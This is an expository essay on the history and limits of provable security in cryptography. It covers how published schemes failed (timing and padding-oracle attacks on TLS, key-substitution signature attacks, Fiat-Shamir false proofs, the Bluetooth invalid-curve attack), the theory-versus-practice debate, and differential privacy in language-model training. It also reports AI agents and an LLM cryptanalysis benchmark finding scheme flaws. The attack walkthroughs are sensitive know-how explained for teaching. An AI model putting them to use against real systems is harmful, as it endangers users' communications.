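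Charanjit Jutla soon found a scheme that achieved both goals with little more computation than secrecy alone requires. The US National Security Agency then submitted dual counter mode, the method that Rogaway broke in less than a day, as a possible standard. Barreto (2001), in *NSA's new mode of operation broken in less than 24 hours*, said it had taken 18 months to develop. Three other researchers broke it independently. One of them, Wagner (2001), reported under the same title that both variants failed on secrecy and on integrity against an attacker who can choose messages to be encrypted. The three saw no easy way to repair the scheme without making it slower. There was no theorem for a checker to examine, so a checker should have first asked for the definition.

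Bellare and Rogaway defined security for session keys, which each protect a single conversation between two parties, but their definition was too weak. In their game, the attacker controls all communication and can alter, delay and replay messages. It can also start new sessions, obtain the keys of some sessions and take over some users. It then picks a session it has not compromised, receives either that session's key or a random string, and has to say which. In the original version, the attacker could make no further requests after this test, and Rackoff showed that this restriction was a mistake.

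An insecure protocol can pass a security test that comes too late. Suppose Alice and Bob set up a key K securely, except that Bob sends K unencrypted to anyone who sends him the tag of the message "hello" under K. An attacker who has seen only the protocol's messages cannot compute that tag. In the test, the attacker receives K or a random string too late to use it, so the protocol passes. But if Alice's first real message is "hello" with its tag, the attacker can forward the tag to Bob and receive K.

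Bellare and Rogaway fixed the definition by letting the attacker continue after the test. The attacker can then compute the tag from the string it received, send the tag to Bob and see whether he responds with the key. Session keys are meant to be used by other programs, so a definition has to cover what those programs will reveal.

People can also start using a scheme for something its definition doesn't cover. The 1984 definition of a secure signature requires that nobody but Alice can sign a new message under her key, but it doesn't rule out someone making a new key under which her existing signature is valid. In an example from Koblitz and Menezes, players in an online lottery sign their chosen numbers. If Bob can make such a key after the draw, he can claim Alice's prize.

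With the miniature RSA key used earlier, which has modulus 527 and exponent 7, the signature on the message 6 is 99. Bob can publish a key with modulus 779, which is 19 × 41, and exponent 97. Since 99⁹⁷ mod 779 = 6, the signature is also valid for that message under his key. In 2015, researchers found that this type of attack would have worked on a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that identify websites. An attacker could have obtained a valid certificate for any site. Let's Encrypt fixed the protocol before using it.

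### What the model leaves out

In a security game, the attacker sees only the answers to its requests. A real attacker can also measure how long the answers take, how much power a device uses and what radiation it gives off. Cryptographers call these side channels.

Bellare, Goldreich and Anton Mityagin proved that letting an attacker ask whether an authentication tag is valid does not help the attacker forge one. The theorem is correct, but it covers only the yes-or-no answers, not how long a server takes to give them. If the server compares tags one byte at a time and stops at the first mistake, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first byte is right. The attacker can try all 256 values for the first byte, keep the one with the slowest rejection, and move on to the next byte. For a 16-byte tag, this takes at most 4,096 guesses, plus repeats to average out noise, instead of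 about 2¹²⁸.

Koblitz and Menezes trace a longer series of such failures in SSL and its successor TLS. In 2001, Hugo Krawczyk proved that TLS was secure in how it combined tags with a common form of encryption, and wrote that current implementations were safe. His model left out the padding that fills a message's last block.

Two years later, Brice Canvel and colleagues used the padding to read messages. In CBC encryption, the receiver decrypts a block and combines the result with the previous ciphertext block by exclusive-or. The last byte of the message gives the number of padding bytes before it, which can be 0. Suppose the previous ciphertext block ends in the byte 37. The attacker tries other values for that byte and finds that the receiver accepts the padding when it is 82. The last byte of the message is then almost certainly 0, which means that it was 82 before the exclusive-or. The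 original message byte was therefore 82 ⊕ 37 = 119, the code for the letter w. The receiver rejects the altered message either way, but the time it takes can reveal whether the padding was valid, as in Bleichenbacher's attack.

In 2006, a new version of TLS required receivers to treat a message with bad padding as if it had no padding, and to check its tag anyway. This check took slightly longer because there was more data to process, but the designers thought the difference was too small to exploit. In 2011, Kenneth Paterson and colleagues proved the new version secure, on the stated condition that attackers could not tell why a message had been rejected. Two years later, Paterson and Nadhem AlFardan measured the time difference and used it in an attack. The current version of TLS no longer uses CBC, the encryption mode that required the padding.

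OAEP had the same problem. Its proof, which cryptographers repaired in 2001, assumes that all rejections look the same to an attacker. That year, James Manger showed that an attacker could decrypt messages if the receiver's error messages or response times revealed why it had rejected a ciphertext.

Some theorists have tried to include every side channel in the model by assuming that at most, say, half the bits of the key leak. Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can check this assumption for a real device. Fixing one leak can also open another. Programmers sometimes add dummy steps so that a 0 in the key takes as long to process as a 1. An attacker who can cause faults in the device can then find the dummy steps, because a fault there doesn't change the result, and learn which bits of the key are 0.

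A narrower approach works better for timing. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, describes a policy called constant time, which assumes that a program leaks the outcome of every branch and the address of every memory access, and requires that none of this depend on secrets. The tag comparison above violates the policy because where it stops depends on the correct tag. Researchers have built tools that check a program's low-level code against the policy. These tools don't address power or radiation, but they give the checker a specific property to test for timing.

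### When an idealized component becomes a real one

In the random oracle model, an attacker can learn a hash only by asking for it, but a real hash function is a program whose code anyone can read.

In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (2000; first presented in 1998) used this difference to construct signature and encryption schemes that are secure in the random oracle model but insecure with every real hash function. In outline, the signature construction adds a rule to any secure signature scheme. Before signing a message, the signer runs it as a program, with the message itself as input, and compares the output with the message's hash. If they match, the signer publishes the secret key.

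With a random oracle, the attacker has to write the program before learning the hash of its text, so the program's output matches that hash only with negligible probability. With a real hash function, the attacker can submit the function's own code. The program then computes the same hash that the signer compares its output with, so the signer publishes the key. Switching hash functions does not help, because the attacker can submit the new function's code. Canetti and colleagues concluded that a random oracle proof does not rule out structural flaws.

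Nobody would design a signature scheme with such a rule. Koblitz and Menezes argued that all the known counterexamples were contrived in this way and broke obvious principles of good design, so they were no reason to distrust random oracle proofs for ordinary schemes. A 2025 attack on a widely studied protocol weakened this argument.

The attack concerns proofs that a long computation was done correctly. A prover runs a circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications, and convinces a verifier that the result is correct. Checking the proof takes the verifier far less work than rerunning the circuit. The verifier's questions are random, so the Fiat-Shamir method can replace them with hashes of what the prover has sent. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) attacked a standard protocol of this type that is used in practice. For every hash function,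 they constructed a circuit for which a cheating prover can convince the verifier of a false result.

A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose the prover claims that a circuit's two outputs, a and b, are both 0. The verifier picks a random number r and checks that

a(1 − r) + br = 0 modulo 101.

If a and b are not both 0, this holds for at most one value of r, so a cheater is unlikely to pass. With Fiat-Shamir, however, r is a hash. The attacker writes a circuit that contains the hash function, computes r and outputs r and r − 1. If r is 7, the outputs are 7 and 6, and 7 × (−6) + 6 × 7 = 0, so the verifier accepts the false claim that both outputs are 0. In the random oracle model, this attack is impossible because a circuit cannot contain a function that has no code.

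Khovratovich and colleagues extended the attack to any computation. Given a circuit and a false output, they can write another circuit that computes the same function, along with a proof that it gives the false output. Checking what a circuit computes is therefore not enough, because security also depends on how the circuit is written.

Cryptography Engineering's *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) cites the attack as a case where idealized models can create confidence in an insecure scheme. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the situation "still highly contrived" and doesn't expect practical attacks to follow. The attack works on an ordinary protocol but uses contrived circuits, so the danger depends on who chooses the circuit. A service that accepts proofs about circuits written by strangers could be given a contrived one. If the circuit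 is fixed before the attacker knows the details of the proof system, the known attacks need a very deep circuit or extra assumptions.

Daniel Bernstein has suggested treating an idealized model as an assumption that attackers will not exploit any feature of the component. A checker can then look for places where a scheme makes that assumption false. In both of these attacks, the attacker writes a program that contains the hash function's code, and the scheme runs it.

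Idealizing other components can be riskier. Bluetooth devices agree on a key by exchanging points on an elliptic curve, each of which has two coordinates. Both devices then display a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell proved this protocol secure in a model that treated points as abstract objects without coordinates. In the model, the six digits depended on the whole point, but real devices computed them using only the first coordinate.

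Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann published an attack that replaces the second coordinate of each point with 0, yet the six digits still match. Each device then computes a key of 0 if its secret number is even, so a quarter of the time both devices use a key that the attacker knows. The attack worked on all Bluetooth implementations. In Lindell's version, the six digits would almost certainly have differed, so someone could have found the problem by comparing the proof with the specification line by line.

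### AI agents look for the errors

In August 2026, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki released *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, in which AI agents found failures in eight published constructions. In each case the mistake was in how the construction used its underlying hard problem, while the problem itself remained unbroken. Olejnik explains in *AI grinding* that the agents propose many possible attacks, most of which fail, and that the researchers trust none of them until they have tested it.

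One of the papers, published in a journal in August, describes a way to compute on encrypted data. Olejnik found the failure on the day he began examining the paper. The scheme adds small errors to its equations to hide the secret key, then encodes the result. The encoding removes a whole family of errors that the paper allows, much as keeping only remainders modulo 5 removes errors that are multiples of 5. An attacker then has exact equations and can usually compute the secret key from the public one. The paper claimed a reduction from a standard lattice problem, but the reduction did not preserve the distribution of the errors as stated.

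The agents also examined a voting protocol that is meant to protect voters from coercion by letting them make fake receipts. This works only if a coercer can't distinguish the fakes from real receipts. But for every parameter the paper allows, fake and real receipts have different statistics, so a coercer can tell them apart.

A third failure was in a scheme for making commitments, the locked boxes of the three-colouring protocol. Its verification rule lets the person opening the box choose a multiplier and does not forbid 0. If they choose 0, the equation becomes 0 = 0, and they can open the box to any message. Proof systems that rely on the scheme are then no longer sound. Koblitz and Menezes give many older examples where a protocol and its proof both assume that a value has the right form, but nobody checks it.

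*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests the same ability more systematically, by asking AI models to win security games against published schemes that have known weaknesses or that researchers have weakened. According to Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), five leading models broke 65 to 86 percent of the schemes in the first tier, and 6 to 12 second-tier schemes at full strength. The models also found a previously unknown error in the published proof that the encryption scheme KINDI resists chosen-ciphertext attacks, and a new way to recover the key of SpoC, an authenticated encryption scheme.

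Results like these are easy to confirm, because anyone can run an attack or check a counterexample. Failing to find either is much weaker evidence, since the proof could still be wrong.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. It would have rejected the original argument for OAEP at the unproved claim that plaintext awareness was enough. It would also have required the proof about batches of RSA signatures to include the condition that the messages must differ. Barthe cites subtle flaws in security analyses as a reason to use these tools. Some certification schemes for secure products accept machine-checked proofs as evidence.

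A proof assistant does not check whether a theorem means what its readers think it means. In 2006, researchers announced that an automated prover had essentially reproduced Bellare and Rogaway's proof for hashed signatures. Koblitz compared the two proofs and found that the prover's version contained no real reduction, because it never simulated the attacker's requests for hashes and signatures. A later implementation of TLS 1.2 had about 5,000 lines of machine-checked code, but its proof did not cover timing attacks or give concrete bounds.

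TLS 1.3 received even more attention. One of its options lets two machines identify each other with a key they already share. Researchers analysed this option with handwritten proofs, a machine-checked proof and an automated search for attacks, but in March 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack. Suppose Alice and Bob share a key, and each sometimes starts connections and sometimes answers them. When Alice tries to connect to Bob, an attacker sends her own messages back to her. She answers them with the same key and believes she is talking to Bob when she is talking to herself.

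The analyses had missed this because they assumed that no machine would use the same key in both roles. A proof assistant would not have caught the mistake, because the assumption was part of the model. To find it, someone had to compare the model with how people use the protocol.

Even a correct theorem about a program may not apply to the version that runs. Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, often rearrange a program to make it faster. Barthe notes that some compilers do not preserve security properties, so a program that satisfies the constant-time policy as written may violate it once compiled. Researchers have begun to verify compilers too, or to check the compiled code directly against the policy.

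## How the method spread, and the dispute over what its proofs are worth

In the 1980s, few people outside theoretical computer science wanted security proofs, and the theorists who invented them made little effort to change that. By 2009, when Lindell published his proof for Bluetooth, cryptographers routinely cited such proofs in recommending protocols to the public.

### Berkeley, Toronto and MIT

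Goldwasser went to Berkeley in 1979 to study artificial intelligence, and wrote her master's thesis on which machine instructions Pascal programs use most. She told Rosen that she knew nothing about cryptography before she took Blum's number theory course. Blum ended the course with a few recent papers, including Diffie and Hellman's, the RSA paper and Rabin's. Goldwasser also told Rosen that she and Micali had not read Shannon when they wrote their encryption paper.

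He also asked the class how Alice and Bob, who are getting divorced and live in different cities, could toss a coin over the telephone to decide who gets the dog. Goldwasser suggested that Alice pick a secret x and send gˣ mod p. Bob guesses whether x is in the upper or lower half of its range, and Alice then reveals x to settle the toss. This is fair only if Bob can't guess correctly more than half the time. Goldwasser and Micali wrote a proof that he can't, but it contained a mistake. Blum and Micali's generator later used the same bit of x.

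Micali went from Berkeley to the University of Toronto, where he worked with Rackoff. Goldwasser went to MIT to work with Rivest and joined the faculty in 1983, and Micali followed a semester later. Goldreich came to MIT as a postdoctoral researcher. Goldwasser and Micali taught a course that was based on Blum's but included much more cryptography. Micali's students at MIT included Bellare and Rogaway.

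Rogaway said in *Oral History Interview with Phillip Rogaway* (Con Diaz, 2024) that Goldwasser and Micali considered philosophy the only worthy source of problems. By his account, they wanted to discover what privacy and security fundamentally are, and thought of computer security as "distant and banal". Goldwasser says she felt no pressure to find practical uses for her work, since nobody was going to implement it. She and her colleagues published mainly at general conferences on the theory of computing, and few of the people who attended built secure systems.

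One of these conferences, STOC, accepted the encryption paper on its first submission. Goldwasser remembers the audience as friendly, but now thinks they had no idea what she was talking about. In *Proofs Probable*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Bellare credits Goldwasser and Micali with a "social and cultural impact" beyond their theorems, because other researchers found their language of games and adversaries so appealing.

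The 1985 paper on interactive proofs was harder to get accepted. Goldwasser told Rosen that conferences rejected it "like 6-7 times. God knows". But in her lecture on the history of zero knowledge, she went through the submissions and counted four rejections before the fifth version was accepted. The lecture's count is probably more reliable, because the lecture includes the titles and two of the abstracts.

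The paper changed between rejections. The first version, "Proofs with untrusted oracles", was largely about ranking number-theoretic functions by difficulty, and its abstract mentioned only near the end that one user might want to tell another no more than necessary. Rackoff joined for the fourth version. Goldwasser says the definitions improved along the way, and the early simulations relied on a hardness assumption that the authors later removed. Goldreich insists that readers struggled because the ideas were revolutionary, not because the authors presented them badly. He may be right about the later versions, but the first abstract would have given a referee little idea of what the paper became.

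### Why practitioners stayed away

Rogaway blames the gap between theory and practice partly on asymptotic language, which describes what happens as the security parameter grows. DES, the standard cipher of the time, had only one key length, 56 bits. Trying all 2⁵⁶ keys takes a fixed number of steps, so in asymptotic terms the attack counts as efficient and DES as insecure. DES users wanted to know how many messages they could safely encrypt with one key, a question that could not be expressed in those terms.

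The theorists' taste in assumptions also put practitioners off. Theorists liked to build everything from the simplest possible starting point, usually a one-way function, to show how little cryptographers had to assume. The resulting schemes were complicated and slow. Shared-key encryption did not receive a treatment of this kind until about 15 years after public-key encryption did. Theorists and practitioners attended different conferences, and Rogaway says that neither group thought the other had much to say.

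The US government's signature standard, DSA, shows that practitioners around 1991 cared more about efficiency than about security proofs. Koblitz and Menezes once wrote that the National Security Agency could easily have changed DSA to allow a security proof. They later withdrew the remark because the change would have made signatures much longer. They now say that inefficiency would have been enough to prevent DSA's adoption when the agency proposed it, but the lack of a proof was not.

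### Two students at IBM

Rogaway took a job as a security architect at IBM in Austin in 1991, and Bellare joined an IBM office in New York State. IBM sent Rogaway to standards meetings where engineers discussed Kerberos, a system that lets computers on a network verify each other's identities and agree on keys. Kerberos came from MIT, but Rogaway had never heard of it while he was there, and the theorists he knew had written no papers on the problem it addressed.

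One explanation of Kerberos was written as a play in which one character proposes a protocol, the other breaks it and the first repairs it, over and over, until they arrive at Kerberos. Rogaway thought each repair only showed that the designers didn't understand what they were doing. "I wanted a definition, not a dialog," he told Con Diaz. Bellare had found another neglected problem at his office, where engineers needed to authenticate messages arriving at a gigabit per second, too fast for the usual method of chaining DES.

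Bellare and Rogaway decided to look for problems that practitioners already cared about and theorists had ignored. They would build solutions from components that were already fast, such as block ciphers, and state the results in concrete formulas. If they could not find an efficient solution in the standard model, they would use random oracles. Many theorists thought this was backwards. Those theorists wanted to construct block ciphers from one-way functions, while Bellare and Rogaway were happy to get a one-way function from a block cipher.

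Practitioners did not welcome the help at first. Rogaway told someone central to Kerberos's development that the problem it addressed had no cryptographic foundations, and the man phoned Micali to complain. Bellare and Rogaway published their first definitions for this problem in 1993, but a survey of the subject soon afterwards didn't mention them. Rogaway estimates that it took ten years for their work to become widely understood.

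HMAC, a message-authentication method that Bellare, Canetti and Krawczyk published in 1996, caught on much faster. The sender hashes the message together with a secret key, then hashes the result with the key again. This takes little longer than hashing the message once, and engineers could use hash functions they already had. By 2004, HMAC was in ordinary web browsers. Rogaway estimated that about half the papers at the top cryptography conferences were by then in the provable-security tradition.

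Authenticated encryption also became popular after Rogaway adapted its definition to what programmers could manage. The earlier definition required fresh random bits for every message, which programmers often got wrong. Rogaway replaced the random bits with a nonce, which can be a simple counter. TLS now treats encryption as a component that must meet this definition.

### A market for definitions

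Rogaway advises anyone who wants to write a useful definition that "you need a market", and the history supports him. Bellare and Rogaway had definitions and proofs for both message authentication and the Kerberos problem, so the theorems alone can't explain why HMAC spread while the Kerberos result took ten years to do so. Engineers already knew they needed a fast way to authenticate messages. The Kerberos developers believed they had solved their problem, so a definition mostly gave them a reason to doubt their solution.

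Sometimes an attack creates demand for provable security. Chosen-ciphertext security had a definition and a provably secure scheme by 1991, but most designers ignored both until Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on SSL, which exploited servers' error messages. Because the definition already existed, designers could then ask for encryption that met it, rather than just a patch to the error messages.

A definition can also lead to an attack, as it did with the National Security Agency's method for authenticated encryption. Rogaway says the first person to define a complicated goal can usually break all the existing protocols for it with little effort.

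### Encryption as a symbol

Another group of researchers had been proving properties of protocols since the early 1980s without using probability or reductions. They followed a paper by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, the same Yao who helped define pseudorandomness. In this approach, an encrypted message is a symbol, {M}ₖ, where M is the message and K is the key. An attacker can do only four things: split a pair of messages, join messages into pairs, encrypt with any key it has, and turn {M}ₖ into M if it has K.

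For example, an attacker who sees the pair ({0}ₖ, K) can use K to decrypt the first half. If K is encrypted under another key, L, the attacker has neither key and sees only two locked boxes, (□, □). The attacker would see the same thing if the message were 1 instead of 0. Two pieces of data are equivalent in this system if the attacker sees the same pattern of readable parts and boxes in both.

Protocol designers found these rules easy to use, and programs could apply them automatically. Researchers discovered many attacks this way. But the method has an obvious weakness, because it treats ciphertexts as symbols when real ones are strings of bits. If a message is encrypted with a one-time pad, an attacker can flip any bit of the message by flipping the same bit of the ciphertext. The symbolic attacker has no rule that allows this, so a protocol could be secure against that attacker and still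 fail with a real cipher.

Most cryptographers in the tradition of Goldwasser and Micali did not regard this work as real cryptography, because it modeled encryption without defining it. Rogaway was amazed to discover a community that proved theorems about cryptographic protocols but never came to the main cryptography conferences. He considered the split unhealthy and argued that his own side's definitions also relied on unrealistic models, since they ignored side channels.

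Abadi and Rogaway (2000), in *Reconciling Two Views of Cryptography*, connected the two approaches. They proved that if two pieces of data are equivalent in the symbolic system, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the corresponding strings of bits, provided that the encryption scheme is strong enough. The symbolic rules determine how strong it has to be:

- ({0}ₖ, {0}ₖ) and ({0}ₖ, {1}ₖ) both look like (□, □). The scheme must therefore hide whether a message repeats, so encryption has to be random.
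- ({0}ₖ, {0}ₖ) and ({0}ₖ, {0}ₗ) look the same too, so the scheme must hide whether two ciphertexts use the same key.
- A long message and a short one both become □, so the scheme must hide length, for example by padding every message to a maximum size.

The theorem also excludes data in which a key encrypts itself, directly or through a cycle of other keys. In the symbolic system, no one can read {K}ₖ, the key K encrypted under itself, without already knowing K. But we can modify any secure scheme so that if the message is the key, the sender transmits it unencrypted, with a mark to show this. The modified scheme still meets the usual definition of security, because an adversary who doesn't know the key can't ask for it to be encrypted, but {K}ₖ now reveals K to everyone. Sloan had noticed the same gap in the definition of public-key encryption. Researchers who used symbols had generally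 allowed such cycles without discussing them.

Abadi and Rogaway called their result the computational soundness of formal encryption, meaning that secrecy properties proved with symbols also hold for real algorithms. In a proof system, soundness instead limits how often a cheating prover can succeed. Confusingly, Micali used the name "computationally sound proofs" for proof systems that are sound only against efficient provers.

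The theorem covers attackers who examine data but not those who alter messages, and the paper left signatures, hash functions and complete protocols for later work. Rogaway hoped the paper would help the two communities learn from each other, but he told Con Diaz that people may ignore a result like this because nobody belongs to both communities.

### The word "proof"

In July 2004, Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes posted *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2004). They argued that the theorem-proof style of mathematics is "of limited relevance" to cryptography and often makes papers confusing and misleading. Within a week, Eric Rescorla, an engineer who worked on the TLS standard, recommended the paper to a cryptography mailing list (Rescorla, 2004).

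Koblitz and Menezes objected mainly to the word "proof". Most people accept a proved theorem without question, and only specialists expect to read the proof. A company that buys a "provably secure" product may not know that the theorem depends on an unproved assumption and an idealized model. Researchers may also see no reason to examine a scheme already proved secure. Koblitz and Menezes would rather call such a result an argument, since people expect to be able to follow an argument and disagree with it.

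They also give an example in which a proof led to a weaker protocol. Krawczyk designed a faster version of a protocol for agreeing on keys and dropped a check on public keys because his proof did not seem to need it. The original designers had included the check to stop a known attack, and some versions of the new protocol were vulnerable to it. Krawczyk's proof also had errors.

Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called Koblitz and Menezes's claims "utterly wrong" and wrote in the abstract that it felt "ridiculous" to have to answer them. He later gave his argument for definitions and reductions in his preface to a book about Goldwasser and Micali. Rules of thumb can work when designers know the conditions their product will face, but in cryptography an adversary chooses the conditions and will probably try what the designer dismissed. Designers therefore need definitions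 and reductions, which in his view turned cryptography from an engineering discipline into a science. Koblitz and Menezes have since said that they are not postmodernists and that they do believe in scientific progress.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Goldreich was defending definitions and reductions as a way to do research, and the failures that Koblitz and Menezes collected do little to undermine that defense. Many of those failures came from definitions that were too weak or proofs that nobody had checked, and the remedy was a better definition or a correct proof. The people who found the problems often worked in the same tradition. Shoup found the gap in the proof for OAEP, and Rackoff found the flaw in the definition of session keys.

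Koblitz and Menezes make the stronger case about how cryptographers describe their results. In 1998, Shoup wrote that a security proof rules out "all possible shortcuts", even unimagined ones, and leaves an attacker only the underlying hard problem. This is true of attackers who stay within the proof's model, but attackers on TLS went outside it by measuring response times. The claim that proofs discourage scrutiny is harder to assess. The gap in OAEP's proof went unnoticed for seven years while the scheme became part of a standard, but nobody knows how closely people would have studied OAEP without a proof.

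Some people on each side conceded points to the other. Koblitz and Menezes say that they are "not opposed to proofs in cryptography", and agree with the cryptographer Jonathan Katz that it would be snobbery to reject them for falling short of pure mathematics. They add that when a designer gets stuck on a proof, the obstacle may point to a real attack. Among those who favored proofs, Bellare had already admitted in 1999 that "provable security" was a somewhat misleading name. In 2004, Rogaway wrote of a "crisis of complexity", in which definitions and proofs for complicated goals no longer convinced him. In 2019, however, Goldreich still called heuristics a very dangerous way to design cryptography.

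Richard Lipton, who found the leak in telephone poker, wrote in *breaking provably secure systems* (2010) that Koblitz had made some serious points, and joked that he might lose his "theory membership card" for saying so. He recalled a researcher named Gerry who wanted to prove that an operating system did not leak information, and who had a formula that was supposed to express this. Lipton showed him that the formula was true of every possible function, so proving it would reveal nothing about the operating system. Gerry was not embarrassed, and said they would just have to find another formula to prove.

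Some people between the two camps use proofs to guide a design but not to certify the finished product. Koblitz and Menezes quote Jean Paul Degabriele, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson, who work on provable security and find practitioners' skepticism understandable. If practitioners take a proof as an absolute guarantee and an attack from outside the model then succeeds, they may lose confidence in the whole field. Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot argue that neither a proof nor a long record of failed attacks can show that a real system is immune. They think the useful question is how far the properties of the mathematical system carry over to the real one.

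A decision by the IETF, which publishes internet standards, illustrates this middle position. Researchers had proved that for Schnorr signatures, a widely used type, attacking any one of many users is about as hard as attacking a single user. Thirteen years later, Bernstein found a flaw in the proof and showed that the result could be restored if signers included their public key in what they hash. The IETF then made this mandatory. Other researchers later proved the result without the change, but under stronger assumptions. Hashing a few extra bytes takes almost no extra computation, so the IETF had good reason to be cautious. But the known proofs for a single user lose too much in the reduction to justify the key lengths people use, so the standard still relies on the best known attacks to justify those lengths.

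## Cryptographic definitions that machine learning has taken over

Publishing statistics about a group of people, or training a model on their records, is a harder task than encrypting a message, because the output has to be useful to strangers and still protect each person. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, who had helped to define non-malleable encryption, and three colleagues adapted the indistinguishability test to this task. Their definition, now called differential privacy, has become the standard one for private data analysis. Researchers have also adapted interactive proofs to AI by having models debate each other or prove that their answers are correct.

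### Datasets that differ in one record

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, consider a program M that uses random numbers to answer questions about a dataset. Let x and x′ be any two datasets that differ in one person's record. M meets their definition if, for every possible output t,

Pr[M(x) = t] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = t].

At ε = 0.1, changing one record can make an output at most about 10.5 percent more likely. The bound holds against adversaries with unlimited computing power, even if they know every other record.

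Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its 10,000 patients smoke, and the true count is 3,000. It adds random noise from a distribution in which each further step away from zero is less likely by a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.1, the published count is off by about 10 on average, so the hospital might publish 3,007. If one smoker's record were changed to non-smoker, the true count would be 2,999, and the hospital would be only slightly less likely to publish 3,007. The noise depends on how much one record can change the answer, not on the size of the dataset, so larger datasets give more accurate percentages.

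The definition still allows anyone to learn about people in general. If a study finds that smoking causes heart disease, an insurer can revise its estimate of a known smoker's risk, whether or not that smoker took part in it.

A cryptographer would normally want ε to be negligible, say 2⁻⁴⁰, but Dwork and colleagues used a hybrid argument to show that this would make the output useless. If we start with the records of a million smokers and change them one at a time until nobody smokes, each step changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. All the steps together change it by a factor of at most e^(1,000,000ε), or about 1.000001, so nobody could tell from the output whether everyone smokes or nobody does. For n records, ε therefore has to be at least roughly 1/n.

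With a larger ε, the usual measure of advantage no longer protects people. Suppose a program picks one person at random from a million and publishes their record. Changing one record affects the output only one time in a million, so a distinguisher's advantage is at most one in a million, but the program exposes somebody every time. Dwork and colleagues' definition rules this out because it compares probabilities by their ratio rather than their difference. The program can publish the changed record from one dataset but not from the other, so it fails the definition however large ε is.

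Privacy losses add up. If M answers 20 questions at ε = 0.1 each, the answers together satisfy the definition with ε = 2, even if the person asking chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The data's owner can therefore set a limit on the total ε and stop answering when it is reached. Further computation on the answers doesn't increase ε, because it doesn't use the data again.

To see what a given ε means, suppose a fair coin toss decides whether to include your record, and an attacker who sees the output guesses how the coin landed. The output can favour one side by odds of at most e^ε to 1, so the attacker is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023, *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*).

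| ε | Largest possible odds | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 to 1 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 the theorem still holds, but it no longer rules out an attacker being almost certain. Real attacks may be much less successful than these limits allow.

### A private language model

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters many times, each time in a direction computed from a batch of training examples. In the usual private version of this method, the trainer shrinks any example's contribution that exceeds a fixed size, then adds noise to the total. Each adjustment is then a noisy answer to a question about the data, and the privacy losses add up over the run. The guarantee adds a second number, δ, to the right side of the inequality to allow for rare outputs that exceed the limit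 on the ratio of probabilities.

Google trained a model with a billion parameters this way and described it in a technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025). The model's privacy guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each of the 100,000 adjustments to the model used about 518,000 sequences, because a larger batch reduces the effect of the noise. The table compares the model's scores with those of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and a similar model trained without the privacy guarantee.

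| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In an announcement also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) estimate that privately trained models are roughly five years behind non-private ones. The gap was larger on HellaSwag, where VaultGemma scored below GPT-2. Its largest drop relative to Gemma 3 was on TriviaQA, probably in part because a private model can learn little from a fact that appears only once in its training data.

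Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know" it. Google's own test supports this. When given 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, the model never produced the next 50, even approximately, though all the earlier Gemma models sometimes did. But the theorem guarantees less than this description suggests, because at ε = 2 it allows one sequence to make an answer seven times more likely.

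Because the unit is a sequence, the guarantee counts each copy of a document as a separate record, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies, the same chain argument gives only ε = 14, which would let an attacker be right more than 99.9999 percent of the time. Sinha and McKenna say it would be better to protect all of a user's data as one unit where developers know which data came from whom.

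### The claim that privacy and usefulness conflict

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, argue that this kind of privacy is incompatible with a useful model. In their game, the adversary chooses all but one of the training records and proposes two candidates for the last. The trainer secretly picks one candidate, trains the model and gives the model to the adversary, who must guess which candidate was used. If the adversary's advantage is *a*, it wins with probability ½ + *a*.

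Their proof uses a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs. We start with n correctly labelled pictures and swap the labels one at a time, until every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat". A classifier that learned from the first set says "cat" when it sees a cat, and one that learned from the last set says "dog". Its answers must change somewhere along the chain, and each step can contribute only a little if the adversary's advantage is small. The classifier's accuracy is therefore at most

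½ + na.

If a is negligible, this is barely better than tossing a coin, and Villa and colleagues conclude that a private classifier cannot distinguish cats from dogs.

The inequality is correct, but the conclusion doesn't apply to differential privacy as people use it. With 60,000 pictures and ε = 1, the advantage can be as large as 0.23, and the formula's upper limit on accuracy is about 13,900, which rules out nothing because accuracy can't exceed 1. For the formula to rule out 90 percent accuracy, the advantage would have to be below about 7 in a million, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.00003. Dwork and colleagues made the same argument in 2006 to explain why they didn't require a negligible ε.

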